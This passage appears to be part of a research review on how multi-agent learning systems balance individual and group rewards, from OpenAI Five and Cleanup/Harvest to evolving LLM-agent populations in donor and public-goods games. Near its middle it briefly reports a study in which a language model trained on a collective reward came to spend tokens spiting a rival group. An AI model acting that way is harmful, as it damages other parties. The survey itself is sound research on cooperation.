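OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, learned from this mixture. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) calls *t* "team spirit".

Early in a game, gaining 100 gold was worth 0.6 points. With a team spirit of 0.3, the hero that gained the gold received 0.456 points and each team-mate received 0.036. With a team spirit of 1, each of the five heroes received 0.12. Even with a team spirit of 0, some rewards went to every hero, including 5 points for winning the game, so heroes had some reason to help their team.

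Berner and colleagues wanted agents that would act for the whole team, but they started with a low team spirit so that each hero would get clearer feedback while it learned to fight. In the main training run, they raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1. They began a second run once the software was final, and after 13 days they started raising team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8. They had planned to raise it to 1 later, but the second run matched the main run's skill first.

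They also compared different values of team spirit directly, but only in early training. Agents with a team spirit of 0 improved fastest at first, but those with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. Agents with 0.5 were the fastest to reach skill ratings of 150 and 175. This is good evidence that the best mix changes as agents learn. The comparison does not cover the later part of the schedule, since the agents in the second run already had a rating of 210 when their team spirit began to rise. Berner and colleagues hypothesize that full sharing is best late in training, but their results do not show this.

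Sharing reward may sometimes make learning steadier. In the second run, agents got worse when they began to use the Divine Rapier, a valuable item that a hero drops when it dies and that allies or enemies can pick up. The first run did not have this problem, and Berner and colleagues suspect this was because they had added the item only after raising team spirit to 1. If they are right, a possible but untested explanation is that an item passing between team-mates changes their individual rewards more than their average.

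### Evolved rewards in Capture the Flag and football

A designer can also let evolution choose the weights. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, did this with population-based training in Capture the Flag, where two teams of two players try to take each other's flag and carry it home. Each of the 30 agents in the population had its own reward weights for 13 events, such as capturing the flag, a team-mate capturing it or losing it to the opponents.

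The game's standard scoring gives a player 6 points for capturing the flag and 5 when a team-mate captures it, which corresponds to a *t* of about 0.91. It gives 1 point for picking up the flag and nothing when a team-mate picks it up, which corresponds to a *t* of 0. The standard scoring therefore has no single *t*, and neither did the evolved agents, because evolution could change each weight separately.

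An agent's fitness was the estimated chance that two copies of it would beat two copies of another agent. The program estimated this from training games between mixed teams, assuming that a team's strength was the sum of its members' ratings. Selection therefore favoured agents that helped many different partners win over any that played well only with copies of themselves.

During training, evolution reduced the weight on picking up the opponents' flag. It doubled both the penalty for letting the opponents capture a flag and the reward for tagging an opponent, which sends that player back to base. Jaderberg and colleagues then tested pairs of agents on a version of the game they had never played, with no opponents. Agents with evolved rewards captured 23 flags per match, compared with 14 for otherwise similar agents trained on the standard points.

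The comparison isolates the effect of evolving the rewards, but not of the balance between own and team reward, because evolution could change all 13 weights at once. Agents rewarded only for winning or losing, a reward the whole team shares, learned nothing. But that reward came only once in a five-minute game, so their failure is weak evidence about the effect of sharing rewards.

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, used a similar method for simulated two-a-side football, with 32 agents and fitness based on match results. Evolution set the weights of four reward terms. Team-mates shared a reward for scoring and a penalty for conceding, and each player also received a reward for running towards the ball and another when the ball moved towards the opponents' goal.

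The reward for running towards the ball quickly lost relative importance, and the players went from chasing the ball to spreading out and passing. In one test, a team-mate stood to the left or right of the player with the ball. Early in training, an agent completed 0 passes in 100 episodes with the team-mate on one side and 31 with the team-mate on the other. Later in training, it completed 76 and 56 respectively.

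One would expect this change as the weight moved from individual to team reward, but the experiments do not show that the new weights caused it. The later agent had 16 times as much training, and evolution had also changed its learning rate and how far ahead it planned. Liu and colleagues compared training with and without evolution, and with and without the extra rewards, but they did not hold the reward weights fixed while everything else evolved.

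Evolution may also work less well when it has too many reward weights to tune. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) reports that extra rewards meant to encourage coordination made players worse overall. Their movement and ball control were similar, but they sent the ball towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly. Possible reasons given in the paper include that the rewards conflicted with each other and that the population of 16 agents was too small to tune them all.

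### When a partial mix beat full sharing

Agents can have individual preferences without being free-riders. In *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020) studied agents that share a task but have their own preferences about how to do it. They proved that such agents can settle on behaviour that is best for the shared task even if their preferences do not fully match it.

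For example, suppose that abandoning the team's best plan would lower the shared task's score by 2 points and satisfy one agent's preference by 1 point. The agent has no reason to abandon the plan as long as its preference has less than two thirds of the weight. In the experiments, some mixes of preference and task reward did better than the task reward alone.

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, found a similar effect in a social dilemma. Their "credo" extends the mixture to three weights that add up to 1, for an agent's own reward, its team's average reward and the whole population's average reward. They tried 21 combinations in Cleanup, the game in which apples grow only if some agents clean the water. Six agents played in three teams of two, and all six had the same credo. The table gives the rewards for four of the combinations.

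| Own weight | Team weight | Population weight | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |

Agents that learned only from their own reward did worst, but agents with a little self-interest earned 33% more than agents that shared all their reward. Under full sharing, four agents typically cleaned and only two picked apples. The cleaners received so much from the two pickers that they never learned to pick. When agents put 20% of the weight on their own reward, two cleaned and four picked.

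The five best combinations all beat full sharing by at least 30%, and four of them gave most of the weight to the team, so the success of 0.2 and 0.8 was not an isolated lucky result. However, the division of labour was probably less reliable than Radke and colleagues' description suggests. They describe a typical run in which four pickers collected about 600 apples each, which would give the six agents an average of 400. The reported average of 305.5 presumably covers all eight runs, so some runs must have produced fewer apples.

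Full sharing rewards agents for the population's average, which is also what Radke and colleagues measured, so its incentives cannot explain why it failed. The best joint behaviour would have earned each agent the most, but the agents did not find it. Radke and colleagues suggest that credit assignment becomes harder as more agents share a reward, which fits the last column of the table for a team of five. They did not test this, for example by giving agents that shared everything a better estimate of their own contributions. If credit assignment is the cause, the advantage of a partial mix should shrink as learning methods improve.

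Radke and colleagues suggest letting agents adjust their weights as they learn, and *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023) develops a framework for this.

### Loyal team members and other teams

Darwin's self-sacrificing tribes succeeded by defeating other tribes, and a shared team reward can also favour gains made at another team's expense. Suppose there are two teams of five, and one agent can take an action that raises its own team's total by 5 points and lowers the other team's by 10. The action raises its team's average by 1 and lowers the average of all ten agents by 0.5. An agent that learns only from its team's average will take it. An agent that learns from a weighted mix of the two averages will hold back only if the population average has more than two thirds of the weight.

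In a competitive game, designers want agents to harm the other team. Berner and colleagues subtracted the opponents' average reward from each hero's own, so a hero gained reward whenever an opponent lost it. Raising team spirit removed conflict within the team without reducing conflict between teams.

Radke and colleagues also tested how agents treat other teams when nothing in the reward encourages harm. They placed 25 agents in five teams and paired them at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, in which a cooperator gave up 1, 2 or 3 units of reward to give its partner 5. Each agent could see which team its partner belonged to. For an agent that learned only from its team's average reward, cooperating with a team-mate raised that average, while cooperating with an outsider lowered it.

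The agents cooperated with outsiders more than this reward would justify. They learned to cooperate widely in five of the nine settings, which differed in the cost of cooperating and in how often team-mates met. When cooperating cost 1 and partners came equally often from every team, nearly all of them cooperated with outsiders too. Radke and colleagues suggest this happened because team rewards varied less and because strong positive feedback from cooperating with team-mates carried over to outsiders. This cooperation is an unreliable safeguard, though, because the agents were failing to maximise their reward, and better learners might discover that exploiting outsiders increases it.

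An observer could also misjudge loyal agents by watching only how they treat their own team. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a method for inferring from agents' behaviour how much weight they give to others. In their model, an agent's reward is its own plus *λ* times the average reward of its companions. A *λ* of 0 means pure self-interest, and a negative *λ* means the agent gains from harming others. They prove that watching agents in several different groups can resolve ambiguities left by watching them in only one. But the model assumes that an agent has the same *λ* towards everyone. An agent devoted to its team would have a high *λ* towards team-mates and a *λ* of zero or less towards outsiders, so an estimate from games with team-mates alone would make it look safer to outsiders than it is.

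## Group fitness in the outer loop of reinforcement learners

When designers mix individual and team reward, they usually choose how much weight each agent gives to the others' rewards. Wang and colleagues at DeepMind instead used an outer loop of population-based training (PBT) to evolve a small network that gives each agent extra reward based on how the other players are doing. The agents learned to cooperate when all the players in a game had the same reward network and the program scored it on the whole group's return, but not under ordinary PBT. But the two set-ups differed in more than the fitness rule, so the result does not show that group fitness caused the cooperation.

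### Cleanup and Harvest

Wang and colleagues used two games, each with five players on a grid for 1,000 steps. A player sees only a 15-by-15 window around itself and earns 1 point for each apple it collects. It can also fire a beam at another player, which takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target, so players can punish free-riders.

In Cleanup, every episode starts with the aquifer too dirty for apples to grow, so no agent gets any reward until one leaves the field to clean the aquifer.

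Harvest requires restraint instead of work. Apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, and they never regrow where there are none within a certain distance. A player that takes the last apple in a patch gains 1 point, while everyone loses the apples the patch would have produced. Five players that collect as fast as they can end up with about 400 apples between them, fewer than they would get by holding back.

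### An evolved reward for other players' success

The population has 50 agents. The program draws five of them for each episode and runs 500 episodes in parallel.

The inputs of the reward network are running totals of each player's points, which shrink by 2.5% per step. An apple counts as 1 when a player eats it, 0.78 ten steps later and 0.08 after a hundred steps. Without this smoothing, the network would compare players at a single moment, when one may have just eaten and another may be about to. If **f** is the list of the five totals, with the player's own total first, the extra reward is

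*u* = *v*₁ max(0, **w**₁·**f** + *b*₁) + *v*₂ max(0, **w**₂·**f** + *b*₂)

Each **w** contains one weight per player, so 14 numbers define the whole network. Depending on their signs, a player can gain or lose reward when others do well. The extra reward does not count towards fitness, so a network cannot spread just by giving its player a large reward.

Wang and colleagues evolved these networks in two ways.

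- Separate networks: each agent has its own network. The program copies the network along with the agent's policy if the agent's own return is high enough.
- Shared networks: all five players in an episode have the same network, which the program scores on their total return. It still scores each policy on that agent's own return.

### Which agents cooperated

Most runs used random matching, in which any five agents could play together. In others, the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. It measured cooperation in Cleanup by how many steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last episode, and in Harvest by how far its return fell below the group's average.

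| Reward network | Matching | Result in Cleanup | Result in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PBT) | Random | Close to 0 points in total | About 400 points in total |
| None | By cooperativeness | Same as ordinary PBT | Same as ordinary PBT |
| Separate | Random | Same as ordinary PBT | Moderately better |
| Separate | By cooperativeness | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | Very high | Very high |

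Shared networks did as well as, but no better than, a hand-designed reward called inequity aversion, which penalises a player for earning more or less than the others. Earlier researchers had found good settings for that reward by trying many combinations, a search that evolution made unnecessary.

Matching by cooperativeness had no effect on agents without a reward network, probably because these agents still learn to free-ride during play, whoever their partners are. A reward network changes what agents learn, and evolution can preserve the network.

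The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights (*v*₁ and *v*₂) was close to zero, and Wang and colleagues concluded that it was enough for players to gain reward when others did. This arrangement is similar to the mixed rewards that designers use for team games. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because players also had to discourage one another from taking too many apples.

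Wang and colleagues also tried a forward-looking signal, which replaced each player's recent points with its own estimate of its future reward. Shared networks with this signal did better than ordinary PBT, but they were less stable and generally did worse than the backward-looking ones, probably because agents have to learn to make good estimates before the signal becomes useful. In Harvest, agents with the forward-looking signal also used the beam more, and points were distributed less equally.

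The shaded bands on the paper's graphs of total reward show variation among the agents in a population, not between independent runs, so they give little idea of how reliably evolution finds a cooperative network.

### Sharing and group scoring changed together

The shared and separate networks differed in who had them and how the program scored them. The five-player public-goods game with a multiplier of 3 shows why this matters. Suppose a generous network adds 0.3 times each partner's payoff to a player's reward, and a selfish network adds nothing. Contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 0.4 and raises its four partners' payoffs by a total of 2.4. With the generous network, contributing changes the player's reward by −0.4 + 0.3 × 2.4, or +0.32, so the player learns to contribute. With the selfish network, it learns to free-ride.

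The table shows how much higher a generous network scores than a selfish one under four combinations of ownership and scoring.

| | Score is one player's return | Score is the group's return |
|---|---|---|
| Each player has its own network | −0.4 (tested) | +2 (not tested) |
| All five players share a network | +2 (not tested) | +10 (tested) |

Generous networks lose in only one of the four cases. When all players share a network, no player can free-ride on partners with a more generous one, so there is no within-group selection between networks. Each player's return is then on average a fifth of the group's, so both scores rank the networks in the same order, as they did for teams of cloned robots. By this reasoning, either sharing or group fitness alone would have been enough.

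Cleanup and Harvest are much harder to learn than this game, and the untested combinations might fail in practice. If separate networks were scored on the group's return, for example, the partners' networks would add noise to each network's score. Two further conditions would fill the gaps in the table: shared networks scored on the return of one randomly chosen player, and separate networks scored on the group's return.

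The third difference was that shared networks evolved in their own population, so each had to work with many different policies, whereas the program copied each separate network together with its policy. Researchers could test the effect of this by drawing five different networks from a common pool, one for each player, and scoring each network on its player's return. In the public-goods game, a generous network would still be at a disadvantage of 0.4, so evolving networks in their own population probably does not explain the cooperation by itself, but it may help evolution find good networks faster.

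The design also doesn't test whether a cooperative network can survive alongside a selfish one, because the program prevents players with different shared networks from meeting. Du and colleagues write that agents with mixed motives need to cooperate with like-minded partners and still resist exploitation. If four players with the generous network met one with the selfish network in the public-goods game, each contributor would earn 1.4 and the free-rider 2.4.

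Some pressure towards free-riding remains, because the program scores each policy on its own return. A policy that cleans less than its partners should score higher and get copied more often. The agents cooperated anyway, so learning from the shared reward presumably outweighed this pressure.

Wang and colleagues compare reward networks to plasmids and cultural norms because policies keep switching from one network to another. Plasmids are pieces of DNA that bacteria can pick up from one another, and cultural norms can spread independently of the success of any individual.

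### Cooperation under individual fitness

The runs with separate networks are better controlled because only the matching changed. Agents that were scored on their own return failed to cooperate in Cleanup when the program matched them at random, but did very well when it matched them by cooperativeness. Cooperation therefore doesn't require group fitness if there is enough assortment. However, the program could measure exactly how much each agent had cleaned, and real agents rarely have such a reliable signal.

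Altruism can also benefit the altruist when partners recognise each other's preferences. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) simulates individuals that play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs and reproduce in proportion to their own payoffs. Each individual inherits a weight between 0 and 1 for its partner's payoff and puts the remaining weight on its own. Both players know each other's weights and choose a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions from which neither would gain by switching alone.

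For example, suppose each player gets 4.5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0. A player that gives its own payoff a weight of 0.85 and its partner's a weight of 0.15 values mutual cooperation at 4.5 and exploiting a cooperator at 0.85 × 5, or 4.25, so it prefers to cooperate with a cooperator. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 0.15 × 5, or 0.75, and defecting at 1, so it defects. It will therefore defect against a purely selfish player, which always defects.

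In Salahshour and Couzin's simulations, the payoff for exploiting a cooperator was also 5, and cooperation evolved when the payoff for mutual cooperation was above 4, even when anyone in the population could meet anyone else. This result depends on players knowing each other's weights. Agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment could not see one another's reward networks, which may be one reason agents with separate networks stayed selfish under random matching.

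McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, let learning rules evolve according to their long-run payoffs. Purely selfish learning was unstable in most of the classic two-player games, and selection favoured rules that took the other player's payoff into account. With only two players, each one's learning rule strongly affects what the other learns, but this effect is presumably weaker in a group of five whose members change every episode.

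A designer can also write relatedness directly into the reward. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each agent a sequence of genes and added other agents' payoffs to its reward, each weighted by the fraction of genes the two agents shared. In one experiment, 64 agents with different six-gene sequences played a prisoner's dilemma and could recognise each opponent. They learned to cooperate with an opponent when this fraction was larger than the ratio of cost to benefit, in line with Hamilton's rule.

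The agreement with Hamilton's rule follows from the way Rosseau and colleagues defined the reward. The agents' genes also never evolved, so the experiment does not test whether selection would produce such a reward. It might well produce a less generous one. Each gene had two variants, so two agents typically matched at about half their genes by chance. If helping costs 1 and gives a benefit of 3, an agent will help such an opponent, because half of 3 is more than 1. But relatedness in biology counts only similarity above the population's average. By that measure these two agents are unrelated, and selection would not favour the help.

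### Agents that cannot see one another's rewards

Wang and colleagues gave each reward network perfect information about the other players' rewards, which they acknowledge real systems usually lack. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, show that agents can do without this information. During training, each agent receives the other agents' observations and actions, but not their rewards. It learns a model of its own reward and uses that model to estimate the others' rewards from their behavior.

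In Cleanup with five agents, agents with estimates of one another's rewards produced about as many apples as agents given the true rewards. In Harvest, agents with the estimates could earn twice the return of purely self-interested learners, but agents with the true rewards earned even more. Mohamed and colleagues chose the form of each social reward and tuned its settings by trial, so the experiment shows that such rewards can work without perfect information but doesn't test whether they would evolve.

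Their results also raise doubts about inequity aversion as a benchmark. With true rewards in Harvest, seven inequity-averse agents finished with an average total of −1,935 points, because they almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Each hit takes a combined 51 points from the shooter and target, so this total equals about 38 hits and no apples. The experiment differed from Wang and colleagues' in the number of players and the learning algorithm, so it does not contradict their result, but it suggests that inequity aversion works in Harvest only under some conditions.

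Mohamed and colleagues also tested forward-looking signals. When agents could see the whole map, a forecast of future reward helped inequity-averse agents in Cleanup, since an agent that has just cleaned looks worse off than it is. When agents could see only a 15-by-15 window, the same forecast destroyed cooperation, because agents reacted to differences that came only from seeing different parts of the map. Wang and colleagues used a window of the same size, so this may have contributed to the poor results of their forward-looking networks. (Their signal was not quite the same, however, since it used each player's own forecast.)

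### What a group score leaves out

A group's total return can be high even if some members get nothing. In Mohamed and colleagues' Cleanup experiments, the most productive group of five agents collected 1,530 apples per episode, but its poorest member got none. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Another version of the agents collected about 12% fewer apples but divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

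Mohamed and colleagues therefore also used Nash welfare, a kind of geometric mean of the agents' returns. It is 50 when two agents get 50 apples each, but only about 9 when one gets 100 and the other gets none. The most productive Cleanup agents had a Nash welfare of 70, compared with 270 for the more equal ones. An outer loop would therefore pick the most productive agents if it scored the group's total, but the more equal ones if it scored Nash welfare.

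*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) tested such a choice in an automated outer loop. One language model wrote a program that controlled all ten players in Cleanup. A second model, acting as a researcher, changed the first model's instructions, feedback and helper code, and kept the changes that raised a group score. The score was either the total return or the return of the worst-off player. In this version of the game, a player lost 1 point for cleaning. The table gives averages over two runs.

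| Model writing the program | Score used | Total return per step | Worst-off player's return per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total | 3.20 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off player | 3.16 | 290 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Total | 3.12 | −196 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off player | 2.57 | 179 |

Protecting the worst-off player reduced the group's total return by only about 1% with Gemini, but by about 18% with Sonnet. The researcher model added a way to share the cleaning in all four runs scored by the worst-off player's return, and in none of the four scored by the total return. In three of the runs with sharing, players took turns cleaning, and in the fourth they all switched between cleaning and collecting at the same time. Because one program controlled every player, Gallego's experiment compares two kinds of group fitness but provides no evidence about individual fitness.

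Feedback can also make a group more equal without a change in the score. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) examined a similar program-writing system without the researcher model. Adding measures such as equality to the feedback raised Gemini's equality in Cleanup from 0.13 to 0.54, and Gemini's total return was also highest with this feedback.

Another option is to include the group's result in the reward that agents learn from, but the cooperation may not carry over to other situations. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports tests of a language model trained on a collective reward. In a stag hunt, where players earn most by hunting a stag together but do badly if they try it alone, the share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% during training. In another test, the model came to use fewer tokens to spite a rival group and more for itself and its own team. A pool that would have benefited all eight agents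 never received more than 1% of the tokens.

### What later experiments have repeated

Later work supports the starting point of Wang and colleagues' experiment. In Mohamed and colleagues' version of Cleanup, self-interested learners also rarely cleaned, and rewards that depended on other players' success again led to cooperation.

The closest parallel to the evolved shared networks is a model of social norms in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022). It simulates individuals that learn which role gives them the highest payoff, even if the group also needs roles with low payoffs. Everyone in the group follows the same norm, a table that specifies how much someone in one role must reward or punish someone in another. In each round, the program alters the norm and keeps the new version if it raises the group's average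 payoff minus a small penalty for each rule.

The evolved norms made individuals in well-paid roles pay others to do the necessary but badly paid work. Groups with these norms earned more than groups of purely self-interested or purely altruistic individuals. This supports the idea that a shared rule scored on the group's payoff can lead selfish learners to cooperate. But Yaman and colleagues also combined sharing with group scoring, so their model has the same gap. It simulates only one group at a time, and nobody can refuse to follow the norm.

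Other recent studies of outer loops do not test the choice between individual and group fitness. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) compares simulated organisms with and without reinforcement learning, scoring each organism on its lifespan, number of offspring and energy. With one type of neural network, the two versions that used reinforcement learning reached average scores of 335,000 and 299,000, compared with 150,000 for evolution alone. *LERO* (2025) uses a language model to evolve reward functions with individual and group terms, but agents have no reason to free-ride in its task.

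None of these experiments repeats the evolution of shared reward networks in Cleanup and Harvest, or tests the two missing combinations of ownership and scoring. The computing required may be part of the reason. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that training in Melting Pot, a widely used collection of games like Cleanup and Harvest, takes either more than 1,000 processors or a great deal of time. The code for several of Melting Pot's standard learning algorithms is also not public.

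Guo and colleagues provide open versions of both games that train at least 50 times faster on a machine with 14 processors and one graphics card. Their software includes learners with individual, common and partly shared rewards, but no evolutionary outer loop. A researcher who added one could test each of the four combinations in several independent populations.

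## Selection among language-model agents

Wang and colleagues' outer loop copied the weights of small neural networks. Researchers who evolve language-model agents usually leave the model's weights fixed and copy text instead. An agent may inherit a system prompt (standing instructions read before each task), advice from earlier agents, or a store of memories. In some experiments it inherits only a choice of model and a general attitude, such as "selfish".

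When a language model rewrites a successful prompt, its own tendencies can push every copy in the same direction, unlike the random errors that occur when a program copies a genome. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* describes 50 GPT-4o agents that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with strategies written in English, French or Hindi. Cooperation lasted for 100 generations in all three languages, but its stability depended partly on the language. The language does not change the payoffs, so the difference probably comes from how the model reads or rewrites the prompts.

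### Ten generations of a donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind, in which twelve copies of one model play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the program pairs the agents, and one member of each pair can give the other any amount, which the program doubles. Agents end with 10 units each if nobody gives, and with an average of 30,720 if every donor gives everything. No two agents meet twice, but a donor sees what the recipient last gave, so it can refuse to help a free-rider.

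In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, the six agents with the most units survived each generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each modified those strategies to create its own. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs per model. They scored agents individually in a single population, so selection could favour generosity only if generous agents received enough in return.

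Average winnings rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. Even with Claude, cooperation failed to develop in two of the five runs. In those two, agents gave away 44% and 47% of their units on average in the first generation, compared with 50% to 54% in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation develops only if initial generosity is above some threshold, although five runs are weak evidence for this.

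The ranking of the companies' models has since changed. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four newer models.

### Selection or rewriting

Vallinder and Hughes noticed that Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. Rewriting alone might therefore explain some of the change.

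The Price equation separates the two causes. Suppose the six survivors and the six discarded agents all gave 50%, so that generosity had no effect on survival. If the six new agents give 60%, the population's average rises to 55%. The selection term is zero, and the transmission term accounts for the whole increase. Vallinder and Hughes found some selection for generosity, in six generations of the best Claude run and two of the best GPT-4o run, but they describe the effect as weak.

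Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) added a control for this problem in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different system prompts, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote.

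When an agent went bankrupt, the program picked one of the five most profitable agents and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt to create a replacement. The program never gave the payment rule to the agents or the rewriting model. To avoid losing money in the long run, an agent in the accuracy market had to be right at least 80% of the time, and an agent in the token market had to use no more than 100 tokens per answer.

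The neutral control had no payments. In each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten versions of randomly chosen agents. Prompts still varied and passed from one agent to another, but success had no effect on which ones spread. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
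| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral condition | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Pilgrim and colleagues compared the last rounds and attributed three of the four market changes to selection. They could not distinguish the fourth, the rise in token use in the accuracy market, from the neutral condition.

The token market gives the clearest evidence, because selection moved both measures in the opposite direction from the neutral condition. Selection also lowered accuracy, even though wrong answers earned no reward. Agents that showed no working used fewer tokens but made more mistakes, and the surviving prompts included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator".

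The neutral condition's 29-point rise in accuracy was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But it is half as large as the rise in the accuracy market, and ten runs are too few to rule out a bias toward accuracy in the rewriting. The neutral condition's rise may overstate that bias in the accuracy market, where the program replaced only 0.74 agents per round on average, so prompts went through fewer rewrites.

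These agents had no effect on one another's answers, so the experiment did not test cooperation. However, researchers could use the same control in the donor game by choosing the six survivors at random and checking whether donations still rose.

### Hundreds of agents in three dilemmas

Another way to avoid biased rewriting is to have the models write all the strategies before evolution starts. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) asked models for complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and simulated populations that used them. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to larger groups and three games.

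The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into code. Half the requests asked for a Collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half asked for a Selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic". This produced 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game.

All three games last 20 rounds. Players cannot communicate, and they learn only how many others cooperated in each round.

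- In the public-goods game, the multiplier is 2.
- In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes, and each player that doesn't contribute keeps 1 unit.
- In the common-pool game, players take a little or a lot from a stock that regrows. If everyone takes a lot in the first round, nothing is left to regrow.

The population has 512 agents, and each inherits a model and an attitude. One generation goes as follows.

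1. Play: the program forms random groups of 4, or of 64 in a separate experiment, until every agent has played four games. An agent's fitness is its own total payoff, rescaled so that the lowest possible total is 0 and the highest is 1.
2. Imitation: each agent picks another at random from the whole population. It copies that agent's model and attitude with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*β*Δ)), where Δ is the other agent's fitness minus its own and *β*, the strength of selection, is 1.
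3. Mutation: the program replaces each agent's model with a random alternative with probability 0.25%, and does the same separately for its attitude.
4. New strategies: any agent whose model or attitude has changed draws a random strategy of its new type.

An agent has a 50% chance of copying a peer with equal fitness and a 55% chance of copying one whose fitness is 0.2 higher. Selection is therefore weak, but it acts over 2,000 generations. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare ranges from 0% for the lowest total payoff a group can get to 100% for the highest.

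| | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Collective agents, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-goods game | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective-risk game | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common-pool game | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Large groups ended up mostly Selfish and did badly in all three games. The 23% in the collective-risk game is no exception, because a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes scores 24%. (The lowest score goes to a group that falls one contributor short, since its members pay and get nothing.)

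Willis and colleagues conclude that, in groups of four, group selection partly rescued cooperation in the public-goods and common-pool games but not in the collective-risk game. There, Collective agents often contributed more than the group needed, so an agent could stop contributing without putting the benefit at risk.

### What group selection means here

This procedure never scores, copies or removes a group. Willis and colleagues infer group selection from the chance that some small groups consist entirely of Collective agents and do very well. If half the population is Collective, an agent in a group of four has only Collective partners one time in eight, while an agent in a group of 64 almost never does.

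When groups are formed at random, a Selfish agent is as likely as a Collective agent to have three Collective partners. So selection can favour the Collective attitude only if it raises an agent's own payoff over the whole game.

In the common-pool game, restraint can increase an agent's own earnings even if its partners never react, because it leaves more for the agent to take later. Suppose the stock starts at 16 units and the agent has three partners, two who always take a little and one who always takes a lot. Over 20 rounds, the agent earns about 23 units if it always takes a little and about 12 if it always takes a lot.

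In the public-goods game, a contribution of 1 returns only 0.5 to the contributor, so contributing benefits the agent only if doing so influences its partners. Suppose all three partners start by contributing and continue only while everyone else does. Over 20 rounds, the agent earns 40 units if it always contributes (2 per round) but 21.5 if it never does (2.5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 19), so contributing is in its own interest. Gemini's Collective strategies came close to the partners' rule in groups of four.

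Small groups also help Collective agents less than the comparison with large groups suggests. Mutation favours neither attitude, so without selection about 50% of agents would be Collective. In the public-goods game, only 40% were Collective even in groups of four.

| Strength of selection (*β*), groups of 4 | Public goods: Collective | Public goods: welfare | Common pool: Collective | Common pool: welfare |
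|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53% | 71% | 61% | 83% |
| 1 | 40% | 65% | 56% | 91% |
| 4 | 18% | 49% | 12% | 94% |

With strong selection, Collective agents became rare in both games. The common pool still did well because 87% of the agents were by then Selfish agents using Gemini, whose strategies happened to preserve the stock in small groups. The good outcome therefore depended largely on the strategies Gemini produced when instructed to be selfish.

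Altruistic instructions do not guarantee good results for a group. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), some language-model agents that started out altruistic harvested too little from a shared resource and starved.

Selfishness also fared worse in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), which simulated a society of hunter-gatherers with various moral dispositions and found selfishness at a strong disadvantage across 20 runs. Its agents could remember past events, whereas Willis and colleagues' agents were anonymous and could not single out a free-rider. This may explain part of the difference in results, but the two simulations differ in many other ways.

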